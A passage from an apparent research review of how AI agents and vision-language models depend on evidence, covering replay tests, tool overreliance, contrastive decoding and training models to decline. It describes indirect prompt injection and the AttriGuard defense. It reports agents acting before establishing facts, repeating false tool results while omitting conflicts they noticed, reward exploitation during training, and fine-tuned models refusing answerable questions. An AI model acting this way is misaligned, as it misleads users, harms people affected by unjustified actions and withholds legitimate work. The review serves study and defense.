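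Many replays fall between these two designs because the agent continues working after the change. *Repair or Resample?* (2026) feeds recorded results back to the agents up to the chosen point, then reconnects them to live models and tools. The later steps can therefore include recovery, but they can also differ from the original run for reasons unrelated to the change.

A replay can also create a situation that no real run would produce. If the agent had already written "this is a duplicate, so I'll check the policy", that note now contradicts the changed record and may influence the decision. Pakhomov and Nijkamp warn of a similar mismatch between the agent's history and the outside world. For example, if the agent has already issued a mistaken refund, deleting the refund from its history doesn't return the money. The tester has to restart from before the refund or change the account as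 well.

### Checking that a replay is accurate

A replay is useful only if the restored run behaves like the original. Pakhomov and Nijkamp tested this with a simple program in place of a model, in an environment where tools sometimes failed at random. They saved 24 intermediate states and restored five copies of each. All five copies of a state always behaved identically, but they departed from the original run for 9 of the 24 states when tools failed 5% of the time, and for 20 of the 24 when tools failed 20% of the time.

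The saved states had left out the position of the random number generator that determined when tools failed. Saving that position removed every difference. A tester would have missed the problem by comparing the copies only with one another, or by checking only task success, which never changed.

Even an exact restoration leaves the model's own randomness, so an agent that failed once may succeed on a second try without help. Canale and Soulis (2026), in *ReplayRCA*, account for this with a placebo. Their test uses simulated back-office work, such as refunds and product recalls. A second model reads a failed run and proposes one replacement action. The researchers restore the run to that step, substitute the action and let the original agent finish, five times. They then do the same with the agent's original action and calculate

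causal repair = success rate with the new action − success rate with the original action

The best of 13 models, Grok 4.7, scored 51.3 points on 62 failed runs, but no difference between models was statistically significant after correction for multiple comparisons. The placebo made little difference here because the researchers had kept only failures from which the agent rarely recovered on its own (3.5% of the time on average). A placebo would matter more for ordinary failures.

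A successful repair doesn't prove that the replaced action caused the failure, since a later action can sometimes make up for an earlier mistake. But the choice of step does matter, because when Canale and Soulis forced a strong model to make its repair at the last step, its score fell by 17.1 points. They cite a finding that on existing tests of failure diagnosis, by contrast, always blaming the last step agrees with the official label 67 to 96% of the time.

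### When the agent reads its own file instead

Zhang, Chundur and colleagues (2026), in *Same Simulation, Different Evidence*, used full runs and replays to study how agents read a tool's output. The agents answered 158 multiple-choice questions by running PHREEQC, a program that simulates the chemistry of water and minerals. In one condition, the program's report appeared in the agent's prompt. In the other, the agent received only a table of contents and had to open the report to read it. The agent could also tell PHREEQC to write selected values to a separate file, with more digits than the report showed.

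When the GPT models had only a table of contents, they often skipped the report and answered from their own file. In one run, GPT-5.1's file gave the acidity as 2.75065 and the report gave it as 2.751. The options included 2.750 and 2.751, and GPT-5.1 chose 2.750 because it cut off the extra digits instead of rounding.

| Model | Never opened the report | Chose the cut-off value when it was a wrong option | Change in accuracy with a table of contents |
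|---|---|---|---|
| GPT-5.1 | 53.0% | 19 of 27 | −11.3 points |
| GPT-5.2 | 60.3% | 26 of 35 | −7.9 points |
| GPT-5.4 | 41.8% | 15 of 31 | +0.2 points |
| Claude Sonnet 4.6 | 10.5% | 1 of 35 | −0.5 points |

PHREEQC always gives the same output for the same input, so the researchers could rerun all 11,007 simulations and check where each answer went wrong. GPT-5.2 was less accurate with a table of contents in its prompt than with the report, mostly because of errors it made after the simulation. It computed the correct value in 65.0% of runs with the report and 62.5% with the table of contents. Once it had seen the correct value, it chose the right answer 95.3% of the time with the report but only 82.4% with the table of contents.

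The researchers confirmed this with a replay. They stopped 131 of GPT-5.2's runs at the first successful simulation and continued each one both ways, without letting the agent run PHREEQC again. The table of contents lowered accuracy by 9.4 points, with a 95% interval of 4.6 to 14.5. In the full runs, the loss was 7.9 points, with a wider interval of 0.9 to 14.9. The replay is also a cleaner comparison because both versions had the same system prompt, while the tool descriptions differed in the full runs.

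However, this replay couldn't include any benefit from running better simulations. In full runs, GPT-5.4 computed the correct value 80.0% of the time with a table of contents and 73.7% with the report in its prompt. That gain may have offset its mistakes in reading the result, which would explain why its overall accuracy hardly changed.

Telling the agents that the report was the authoritative source almost eliminated skipping, and they answered correctly about 99% of the time once they had seen the right value. Telling them to round correctly didn't help. The choice of file therefore mattered more than the models' knowledge of rounding. Cutting off digits explains only part of the loss for GPT-5.1, which still did 8.5 points worse when the researchers counted truncated answers as correct.

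This behavior could mislead someone running a swap test. If the tester changed only the report, an agent that never opened it would give the same answer. The tester might then conclude that the answer didn't depend on the simulation, when in fact it did, through the agent's own file. To avoid this, the tester would need to change the result before PHREEQC wrote either file.

### Acting before establishing the facts

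An agent can also do the right thing without checking whether it is right. *From Evidence to Action* (Lin, Cao and colleagues, 2026) presents SafeActBench, a set of 656 cases in areas such as customer service, healthcare and smart-home control. Suppose charges C1 and C2 are both for $49.99, and the agent has to refund C2. It first needs to establish that C2 is a duplicate and eligible for a refund, and that the amount is correct. If the agent reads only C1's record and then refunds C2, the refund may be permitted and succeed, but it is right by luck, much like a veridical hallucination, because the agent never established the facts that justify it.

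Lin and colleagues count an action as supported only if the agent has established every required fact, about the right item, before it acts. A program checks this using the record of the run. The result depends on which facts count as required, but two annotators reviewing a sample agreed on whether a requirement was necessary about 93% of the time.

The researchers tested five models, including Claude Opus 5 and GPT-5.6 Sol, each with two harnesses (the software that connects a model to its tools). On the 131 cases that called for a single action, the ten combinations succeeded 31.3 to 61.1% of the time. In 37.0 to 66.9% of the runs where they attempted an action, they acted before finishing the required checks. When they finished the checks first, nine combinations nearly always succeeded, and the other succeeded 83.3% of the time.

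The agents were much better at judging actions than at preparing for them. On 100 of these cases, three combinations recognized a valid action 95 to 99% of the time when given all the evidence, but succeeded only 28 to 52% of the time when they had to gather the evidence and act themselves.

### Available evidence and evidence the model relied on

The record of a run shows what evidence was available to the agent before it acted but, as Lin and colleagues emphasize, not what the model relied on. An agent might read C2's record and then issue the refund simply because the customer asked. The program would count this refund as supported, although the agent would have issued it whatever the record contained. An agent might also base its decision about C2 on C1's record, in which case its action would depend on the wrong evidence.

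To test how agents respond to evidence, Lin and colleagues altered 43 of the single-action cases and ran them with DeepSeek-V4-Flash, GLM-5.2 and Qwen3.8-Flash. In one version, they made a decisive record unavailable. In another, they changed a record so that it ruled out the action, though they could do this for only 22 cases. These are versions of the removal and swap tests in which the agent has to find the evidence itself.

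Withholding the record reduced how often agents acted by 37.2 to 45.2 percentage points, depending on the model, but they still acted in 46.5 to 53.5% of runs without the evidence that would have justified acting. Contradicting the record had a larger effect, a reduction of 54.5 to 70.0 points.

The difference between withholding the record and contradicting it is less certain than it appears from these figures, because the figures for the two conditions come from different sets of cases. When the researchers used a second harness and compared both conditions on the same cases, DeepSeek acted in 5 of 20 under each condition, and GLM acted in 5 of 22 with the record withheld and 6 of 22 with it contradicted.

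In 65 of the 66 runs where an agent acted without the record, it called the tool that should have returned that record. This doesn't prove that the agents noticed the record was missing, since they may have asked the tool for something else or called it after acting. Explicitly warning agents that missing evidence doesn't mean an action is safe made no clear difference.

Oddly, the agents acted less often when the requester said that someone had already checked the missing record and found it satisfactory. DeepSeek acted in 6 of 43 runs, down from 23, GLM in 10, down from 20, and Qwen in 6, down from 23. Perhaps the claim drew attention to the record's absence. But the study measured only what the agents did, so we can't tell from it how they interpreted the claim or whether a decision not to act was a correct refusal.

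### When a tool does more harm than good

An agent that copied every tool result would do very well in a swap test, because its answer would always change to match. It would also repeat every error its tools made. (Hidden instructions in tool results are a related danger, covered in "Using the comparison in training and at run time".)

Zhang, Wan and colleagues (2026), in *Don't Blindly Trust It*, tested whether agents with unreliable tools would be better off without any results. They kept the prompt, available actions and other settings the same and changed only what the tool returned: correct results, no evidence or misleading results. The misleading results were paragraphs from the wrong pages for the two sets of questions that required searching, and wrong numbers from a calculator for arithmetic.

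| Task | Model | Correct results | No evidence | Misleading results |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| HotpotQA (combining facts from several pages) | Qwen2.5-7B | 44.8 | 22.3 | 4.7 |
| HotpotQA | GPT-4o | 65.8 | 52.7 | 2.8 |
| FEVER (checking claims) | Qwen2.5-7B | 84.2 | 67.1 | 11.0 |
| GSM8K (arithmetic word problems) | Qwen2.5-7B | 83.0 | 52.0 | 14.0 |

The HotpotQA scores measure how closely an answer's words match the correct answer's, from 0 to 100, and the other scores are percentages correct. In every row, the agent did worse with misleading results than with no evidence. Comparing only correct and misleading results would have shown that misleading results hurt, but not that the agent could have done better from memory.

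The low scores don't prove that the agents based their answers on the misleading text. GPT-4o used an average of 7.81 of its 8 permitted steps when the HotpotQA results were misleading, so it may often have run out of steps while still searching. The 11% score on FEVER is well below chance, which suggests that many runs ended without a usable answer or with a verdict of insufficient evidence. These models are also much weaker than current ones.

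Agents did much better when they had a chance to recover. When only the first HotpotQA search returned the wrong page, Qwen2.5-7B scored 39.1, not far below the 44.8 it scored when every search returned correct results. A replay that made the agent answer immediately after the first search would not have shown this recovery. Agents don't always recover, though. In a separate test, corrupting only the first search accounted for a large share of the damage to Qwen's results.

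### How often agents adopt false results

In *Agents' Overreliance on Unreliable Tools*, Yang, Song and colleagues (2026) measured more directly whether agents repeat false information. They tested 14 models with three tools: web search for factual questions, a second language model that summarized documents, and a program that ran code for arithmetic. They changed only the relevant part of each result. For example, search results might name a former German chancellor as the current one.

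The adoption rate is how often the false content appeared in the agent's final answer. The override rate is the adoption rate on the questions the model answered correctly without the tool in at least two of three attempts. The table gives averages for the more plausible errors.

| Tool | Accuracy without the tool | Adoption rate | Override rate |
|---|---|---|---|
| Web search | 54.7% | 68.0% | 56.4% |
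| Document summaries | 28.8% | 40.1% | 26.8% |
| Code | 85.3% | 35.5% | 33.5% |

The override rate is more informative because an agent has good reason to use a tool when it doesn't know the answer. In a smaller search test with GPT-5.4, Claude Sonnet 5, Claude Opus 4.8 and Grok 4.6, the override rates still ranged from 33.3% to 40.0%. When search results gave an absurd, unrelated answer, such as "11" for the name of the German chancellor, the 14 models repeated it 12.6% of the time on average.

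A high override rate doesn't by itself show that an agent trusts a tool too much. As with documents that contradict background knowledge, the right response depends on how reliable each source is. Suppose a model gets 90% of arithmetic problems right by itself, a code tool is right 99% of the time, and their errors are independent. When exactly one of them is right, the odds that it is the tool are

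(0.99 × 0.10) / (0.01 × 0.90) = 11 to 1

so the model should normally accept the tool's answer. If the tool were right only 80% of the time, the odds would be more than 2 to 1 in favor of the model's own answer. Search results also deserve more weight for facts that change quickly, and the agents did adopt false results more often for those questions. But all 14 models knew that Laika was the first animal to orbit the Earth, and several still changed their answer after reading search results that named Albert II.

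Agents that notice a problem and don't mention it in their final answers are harder to defend. Two Qwen reasoning models mentioned a conflict in 87.9 to 96.0% of the arithmetic runs in which they adopted a false result, and in most of those runs they also wrote the correct value. Yet across search and arithmetic, only 4.2% of the final answers that repeated false content included a warning. The arithmetic fault was also easy to detect, because the researchers had changed every number the program printed, so asking it for 1 + 1 would have exposed the fault.

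Whether a model adopts false information can depend on how the information reaches it. On average, six models adopted false arithmetic outputs 40.2% of the time when the outputs came from a tool call, but only 1.8% of the time when the same outputs appeared in the user's message. For search results, the rates were nearly the same, at 75.4% and 77.4%. The arithmetic comparison also changed whether the model had access to the tool, so it doesn't isolate the effect of presentation. Still, a swap test with a single prompt may poorly predict how the same model will behave as an agent.

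Yang and colleagues also tried telling models to verify results that seemed to conflict with other information. This reduced the adoption rate from 40.2% to 30.4% for arithmetic and from 75.4% to 70.0% for search, without reducing accuracy much when the tools were correct. Telling models to compare search results with their own knowledge reduced adoption further, to 67.6%, but accuracy with correct search results fell from 94.2% to 90.9%. Any attempt to make an agent more skeptical should therefore be tested with correct results as well as false ones.

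### Predicting the effect of 45 documents from five

Evidence can influence an agent unfairly even if no single document is false, for example when a search engine returns only documents that favor one side of an argument. Testing an agent with many long, one-sided sets of documents takes a lot of compute. *Counterfactual Evidence Audits Predict LLM-Agent Susceptibility to Ranked Context* (Usman, 2026) introduces a short test to predict the results of the longer one.

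The documents were short posts about remote work. An agent read five posts that favored working in an office and, in a separate run, five that favored working remotely. It then made six decisions, such as whether a company should expand its offices. Usman scored each decision 0 for the office-centered option, 1 for the hybrid option and 2 for the remote-centered option. For each model and decision, the effect of n pairs of runs is

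Δ = (1/n) Σ [score after office posts − score after remote posts]

If Δ is −1, the office posts moved the decision one step closer to the office than the remote posts did. Usman used the effect of five posts, without adjustment, as the prediction for 45 different posts. Of those 45, 35 favored one side and ten were neutral. Each effect came from 20 pairs of runs.

The main test covered three open models that had not been used to develop the method, for a total of 18 combinations of model and decision. The rank correlation between the short and long tests was 0.855, where 1 means they ranked the combinations in the same order. The predictions were off by 0.167 on average, compared with 0.436 for always predicting no effect. For example, the effect on Granite 4's choice of work policy was −0.95 with five posts and −1.00 with 45.

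The short test is less reliable for ruling out an effect. Usman treated effects of at least 0.20 in either direction as important. The short test identified 9 of the 13 combinations that had an important effect in the long test, with no false alarms. One of the four it missed was Apertus's choice of team design, where the effect grew from −0.05 in the short test to −0.35 in the long test.

These results cover only one topic. Another language model, Gemma 4, wrote all the posts, and no human reviewers checked whether the two sides were equally persuasive. The short and long tests drew on the same collection of posts, so the study doesn't show that an agent's response to five documents about one topic can predict its response to documents about another. An agent should change its decision when it receives good evidence, so a large effect isn't necessarily a fault.

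The predictions also worked less well for three versions of OpenAI's Codex agent, running GPT-5.6 Sol, Terra and Luna. The rank correlation was even higher, at 0.951, but the 45-document effects were small, and none was statistically significant after correction for multiple comparisons. For Sol, the five-document effect was at least 0.20 on all six decisions, but the 45-document effect was that large on only one. The short test ranked the decisions well but overestimated the risk, so a developer would still need to run the long test before concluding that an agent was easy to sway.

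## Using the comparison in training and at run time

The tests described so far help people study a system before they rely on it, but developers can also build the comparison into the system. At run time, the software can rerun each question with altered evidence before it shows an answer. In training, developers can reward a model for responding differently when the evidence changes.

### Checking each answer

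The simplest run-time check has four steps:

1. The model answers the question with the image.
2. It answers the same question without the image.
3. The software compares the two answers.
4. If they are too similar, the software withholds the first answer or adds a warning.

AshleyLab's *MARCUS* (2026), a companion to the Mirage study, applies this idea to heart disease. Its system has three expert models, one each for electrocardiograms, ultrasound and MRI scans, and an orchestrator that sends them questions and combines their answers. The orchestrator puts each question to an expert in three different wordings, then asks it again without the image. If the expert's confidence is similar without the image, the orchestrator flags a possible mirage. It also calculates a confidence score, which is higher when the three wordings produce the same answer and when removing the image changes that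 answer. If the score is low, the system refuses to answer or adds a disclaimer.

AshleyLab reports a mirage rate of 0% for MARCUS, compared with about 38% for GPT-5 and 35% for Gemini 2.5 Pro. MARCUS correctly answered 67 to 91% of questions about a single type of test and 70% of those that combined several types. Asadi and colleagues say the check preserved diagnostic accuracy. They attribute the 0% mirage rate to the checks around the three experts, because the experts on their own produce mirages at rates comparable to those of leading models.

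If an upload fails, both runs receive the same input, so their answers should be similar. A rate near zero is almost guaranteed, and the orchestrator should flag the answers. Ordinary software could also detect the missing file. A scan from the wrong patient is harder to catch this way, because the expert's answer may well differ from its answer without an image and would then pass the check.

The check needs at least four calls to an expert for each question instead of one. The different wordings justify some of the extra calls because they help show how much the answers vary even when the image stays the same. When *Conviction Without Evidence* (2026) ran a medical model twice on the same 60 questions, its verdicts changed between runs on three questions with the real image and five with a blank one. A single comparison could therefore miss a mirage because the two answers happened to differ.

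False alarms are a bigger problem, because a model that uses the image may still give the same answer without it. Suppose 90% of a clinic's X-rays show no fluid, and a model reads every X-ray correctly but guesses "no fluid" when it has no image. It would have 90% of its answers withheld, all of them correct. Comparing confidence as well as answers would help only if the image made the model noticeably more confident. Asadi and colleagues also suggest comparing the whole distribution of responses to a type of question. The model would then pass, because it reports fluid in 10% of X-rays and never reports it without an image. But this can't identify which individual answers to withhold.

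Asking the model to check itself takes less compute than running the comparison, but it is less reliable. *Verification Mirage* (2026) found that when models verified answers to medical image questions, their errors were strongly skewed towards accepting wrong answers. In *Conviction Without Evidence*, how often the model kept its verdict when challenged didn't depend on whether it had the image. The model got four questions right only when it had the image, and it abandoned all four answers at the first challenge.

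### Checking an agent's actions

An agent's dependence on the text it retrieves can itself be a fault. Web pages and emails may contain hidden instructions meant to take control of the agent, an attack called indirect prompt injection. *AttriGuard* (He, Zhu and colleagues, 2026) presents a defense that checks whether a proposed tool call follows from the user's request or from retrieved text.

Before an agent's proposed tool call runs, AttriGuard rewrites the retrieved text to keep its facts but sound less like instructions. It then asks the agent to choose its next action again, given the same past actions and the rewritten text. If the agent no longer proposes an equivalent call, AttriGuard blocks the original call. Keeping the past actions fixed avoids the unrelated differences that build up in a full rerun. The calls don't have to match exactly, since an agent may word the same email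 slightly differently each time.

Ideally, the defense would measure

log P(call | original text) − log P(call | rewritten text)

A large value suggests the text was steering the agent. Commercial models often don't provide these probabilities, so AttriGuard checks only whether the call appears again.

Some dependence on retrieved text is legitimate. If a user asks an agent to email Alice when a web page is in English and Bob when it isn't, the page should determine which of them gets the email, but it shouldn't cause the agent to email Carol. If the user tells the agent to complete whatever is on a to-do list, the list is supposed to determine the actions, and He and colleagues exclude such cases.

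None of the standard attacks tested against AttriGuard succeeded with any of four models. The defense reduced success on ordinary tasks by about 3% and roughly doubled token use. Attackers who knew how it worked and could keep adjusting their text succeeded 6.6% of the time against Gemini 2.5 with AttriGuard, compared with 29.5 to 82.0% with other defenses.

### Contrastive decoding

Software can also make the comparison each time the model chooses a token. Visual contrastive decoding runs the model on the original image and on a distorted copy, then favors tokens that are likelier with the original. A common formula for the score of token w is

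score(w) = (1 + α) log P(w | original) − α log P(w | distorted)

The software converts the scores back into probabilities. A larger α gives the comparison more influence, and α = 0 leaves the model unchanged.

Suppose someone has edited a picture of an ostrich to give it three legs, and a model is asked how many legs the ostrich has. With the edited picture, the model gives "two" a probability of 0.6 and "three" a probability of 0.4. With a distorted copy, the probabilities are 0.9 and 0.1. With α = 1, the probability of "three" rises to 0.8, so the model gives the right answer.

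In terms of Bayes' rule, the method counts the picture's evidence more than once:

new odds = odds with the distorted picture × (strength of the original's evidence)^(1 + α)

With α = 1, contrastive decoding counts the picture's evidence twice, which can turn a right answer into a wrong one. Suppose a slightly blurred picture of an ordinary ostrich lowers the odds of "two" legs over "three" from 19:1 to 4:1. The answer should still be "two", but contrastive decoding changes the odds to 16:19 and picks "three".

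Implementations usually reduce this risk by excluding tokens that are very unlikely with the original image. One variant distorts the image by removing its most prominent objects, and has improved results on two common tests for invented objects. All versions need a second run or an approximation of one, and none can correct a detail that the model misreads in the original image.

### Rewarding a difference in training

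In reinforcement learning, a model produces several responses to each question, and training makes the higher-scoring ones more likely. If the score depends only on the final answer, a response that ignored the image can score as high as one that used it. *Evidence-RL* (2026) points out that a judge that reads only the text can't fix this, because it can assess whether an answer is plausible but not whether the image caused it.

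Wang, Guo and colleagues (2025), in *Perception-Aware Policy Optimization for Multimodal Reasoning*, add a reward for responses that become less likely when much of the image is hidden. With some technical terms omitted, training maximizes

ordinary objective + γ D − η₁H − η₂H′

D is a Kullback–Leibler divergence, a measure of how far apart two distributions are. It is the average of log [P(response | image) / P(response | masked image)] over the model's responses to the intact image. H and H′ measure the randomness of the model's output with the intact and masked images. γ, η₁ and η₂ set the weight of each term. The researchers typically masked a random 60% of the image.

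In four comparisons, this method, called PAPO, raised average accuracy across eight benchmarks by 4.4% to 5.5% relative to ordinary training. In a fifth, the gain was 17.5%, but ordinary training had broken down in its later stages. One 7-billion-parameter model improved from 58.8% to 61.7%. In a manual review, errors in reading images fell by 30.5%.

The new term can also badly disrupt training because D has no upper limit. Suppose a response has a probability of 0.5 with the image and one in a million with the masked image. Lowering the second probability to one in a trillion adds almost 14 to the log ratio without improving the answer. *To Reason or to Fabricate* (2026) warns that a similar reward in text-only training gives models an incentive to exploit it in this way. When Wang and colleagues set γ too high, average accuracy fell from 47.9% to 34.4%. One collapsed model inserted unrelated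 words into its reasoning.

Using completely black images as masks made collapse more likely and, according to the researchers, taught the model to "attend to the image regardless of its content".

Later methods are meant to make the reward more specific. *VisualFLIP* (2026) masks only the region needed for the answer and caps the extra reward. On Qwen2.5-VL-7B, it did better than training for accuracy alone in three of four categories. *Faithful-MR1* (2026) uses masking to find the words that depend on the relevant region, then rewards attention to the image at those words, but only if the final answer is correct. *VC-OPD* (2026) adds altered images to on-policy distillation, which made a small model rely less on scientific papers in an experiment described earlier.

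### Training models to decline

Another approach is to include missing and mismatched images in the training data, with declining as the correct response. OpenAI did something similar when it rewarded GPT-5 for admitting that content was missing. *Teaching Vision-Language Models to Decline* presents a method called TIDE, which has two stages. The first trains the connection between a model's vision and language components to match each question with its own image. The second uses four versions of each question and minimizes

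¼ [loss(answer | right image) + loss(decline | blank) + loss(decline | similar wrong image) + loss(decline | unrelated image)]

Each loss is the negative log probability of the desired response. A similar wrong image comes from the same field as the right one, such as another chest X-ray, and an unrelated image comes from a different field.

TIDE reduced mirages in all 15 training runs, which covered ten models. Rates of 45 to 88% on blank and wrong images fell to between 3 and 18%. These are the averages for Qwen2.5-VL-7B over four runs:

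| Image and response | Before training | After training |
|---|---|---|
| Blank: mirage | 73.9% | 0.4% |
| Unrelated: mirage | 23.7% | 3.5% |
| Similar but wrong: mirage | 37.5% | 24.4% |
| Right image: declined unnecessarily | 2.6% | 14.8% |

The unnecessary refusals ranged from 3.5% to 25.0% across runs, and the runs with the fewest mirages had the most refusals. In one run, InternVL3-8B declined to answer 44.3% of the questions that came with the right image, and its accuracy fell from 52.9% to 35.9%.

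If a model is given another patient's chest X-ray, it may have no way to tell from the image, because a question like "Is there fluid around the left lung?" makes sense for any chest X-ray. Handling such mix-ups is partly a problem for the hospital's software, and someone still has to check the patient's identity.

One run-time filter, which used a separate model to score how well the image matched the question, stopped mirages about as well as training did for Qwen2.5-VL-7B. In a smaller test, the filtered and trained models both had mirage rates of 6.0%. The filtered model refused unnecessarily 25.8% of the time, and the trained model 29.2%. But the trained model answered 45.4% of questions with valid images correctly, compared with 38.4% for the filtered one, because a filter can only discard answers. The original model, with no filter, got 55.2% right.

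Training a model to decline questions isn't enough by itself to prevent mirages. *Teaching Vision-Language Models to Decline* also reports a control that replaced the blank and wrong images in training with unanswerable questions about the right image. The resulting model still produced mirages for 77.3% of blank and wrong images, compared with 6.1% after training on all four versions of each question.

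A changed response isn't evidence of grounding. If a model changes its answer when given a wrong image that doesn't show what the question asks about, the new answer is as unsupported as it would be with no image. A refusal is better, but it doesn't prove that the model can read the relevant detail. The model may have detected only that the image and question didn't match.

A model can also learn to decline more often regardless of the evidence. *Frame Evidence* (2026) tested two models on 48 groups of questions about several images, before and after fine-tuning. After fine-tuning, a Qwen model switched from a spatial answer to "insufficient information" in 35 groups when images were deleted. It did the same in 28 groups with the original images and in 22 with images added. Its correct answers with the original images fell from 22 to 8. In a test that only deleted images, the model's greater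 tendency to decline would have looked like an improvement.

### Learning the test instead of the task

Ye, Jiang and colleagues (2026), in *Same Reward, Different Skills*, show that higher accuracy can be misleading. They trained one version of Qwen2.5-VL-3B on geometry questions with the real diagrams and another with plain gray pictures in their place, then tested both with the real diagrams. Accuracy rose by 23.8 points in the first version and 12.5 points in the second. Without diagrams at test time, neither version gained more than 5 points over the original model. Someone relying on this removal test would therefore be likely to conclude that both versions had learned to use diagrams, although the second had been trained only with gray pictures.

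Longer training with real diagrams weakened one visual skill. In two runs, benchmark accuracy rose from 17.5% to about 44%, but the share of plot pairs in which the models read a named point's position correctly in both plots fell from 45.5% to about 41%.

Ye and colleagues then built questions that a model can hardly answer without looking at the image, such as the x-coordinate of the lowest point in a plot. Between the two plots in a pair, the lowest point moves, a different point becomes the lowest, or the plot changes in a way that doesn't affect the answer. The model was rewarded for a correct answer in the required format, with no extra reward for changing its answer. After training on plots with 8 or 12 points, a 7-billion-parameter model improved from 42.5% to 87.5% on new plots with 20 points. It scored zero when gray pictures replaced the test plots. In a shorter comparison, training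 on gray pictures produced almost none of the improvement, so this time the skill did come from the images.

A held-out contrast is a kind of change that the model wasn't trained on. Each row below pairs a shortcut with a contrast that would expose it.

| What the model may have learned | Contrast used in training | Held-out contrast | Correct response |
|---|---|---|---|
| Decline if the image is blank | Blank image | Photograph of a cat with a question about an X-ray | Decline |
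| Decline if the subject looks wrong | Cat instead of an X-ray | Same X-ray with only the fluid removed | Change "yes" to "no" |
| Change the answer if the image looks edited | X-ray with the fluid removed | Same X-ray with only a label removed | Keep the answer |
| Decline if the image looks unusual | Heavily blurred X-ray | Darker X-ray with the fluid still clear | Keep the answer |

Changing the subject matter is a weaker test than changing the type of contrast, but still useful. When TIDE left one of its ten fields out of the second stage of training, the mirage rate on the missing field averaged 9.0%, compared with 8.5% after full training on all ten. On MMStar, a separate benchmark with differently constructed swaps, TIDE reduced mirages from 38.0% to 5.2%. Both tests used blank and wrong images, as the training did, so they show that declining to answer carries over to new questions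 but not that the model reads fine detail.

Developers can also change what a signal means. In *Why Didn't It Check?* (2026), a Qwen model received further tool results after making 33 unsupported claims. It withdrew all 33 when the result ruled out the claim and none when a result of the same length and format contained no information. The results used the codes A, B and C, whose meanings varied between cases, so the model couldn't have succeeded with a fixed rule such as withdrawing a claim whenever the result contained an A.

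A contrast stops being held out once developers use it to choose between versions of a model. The TIDE researchers had inspected 712 of their 1,000 test questions during earlier development, so they also reported results for the other 288. On those, mirage rates fell from 40–86% to 2–12%.
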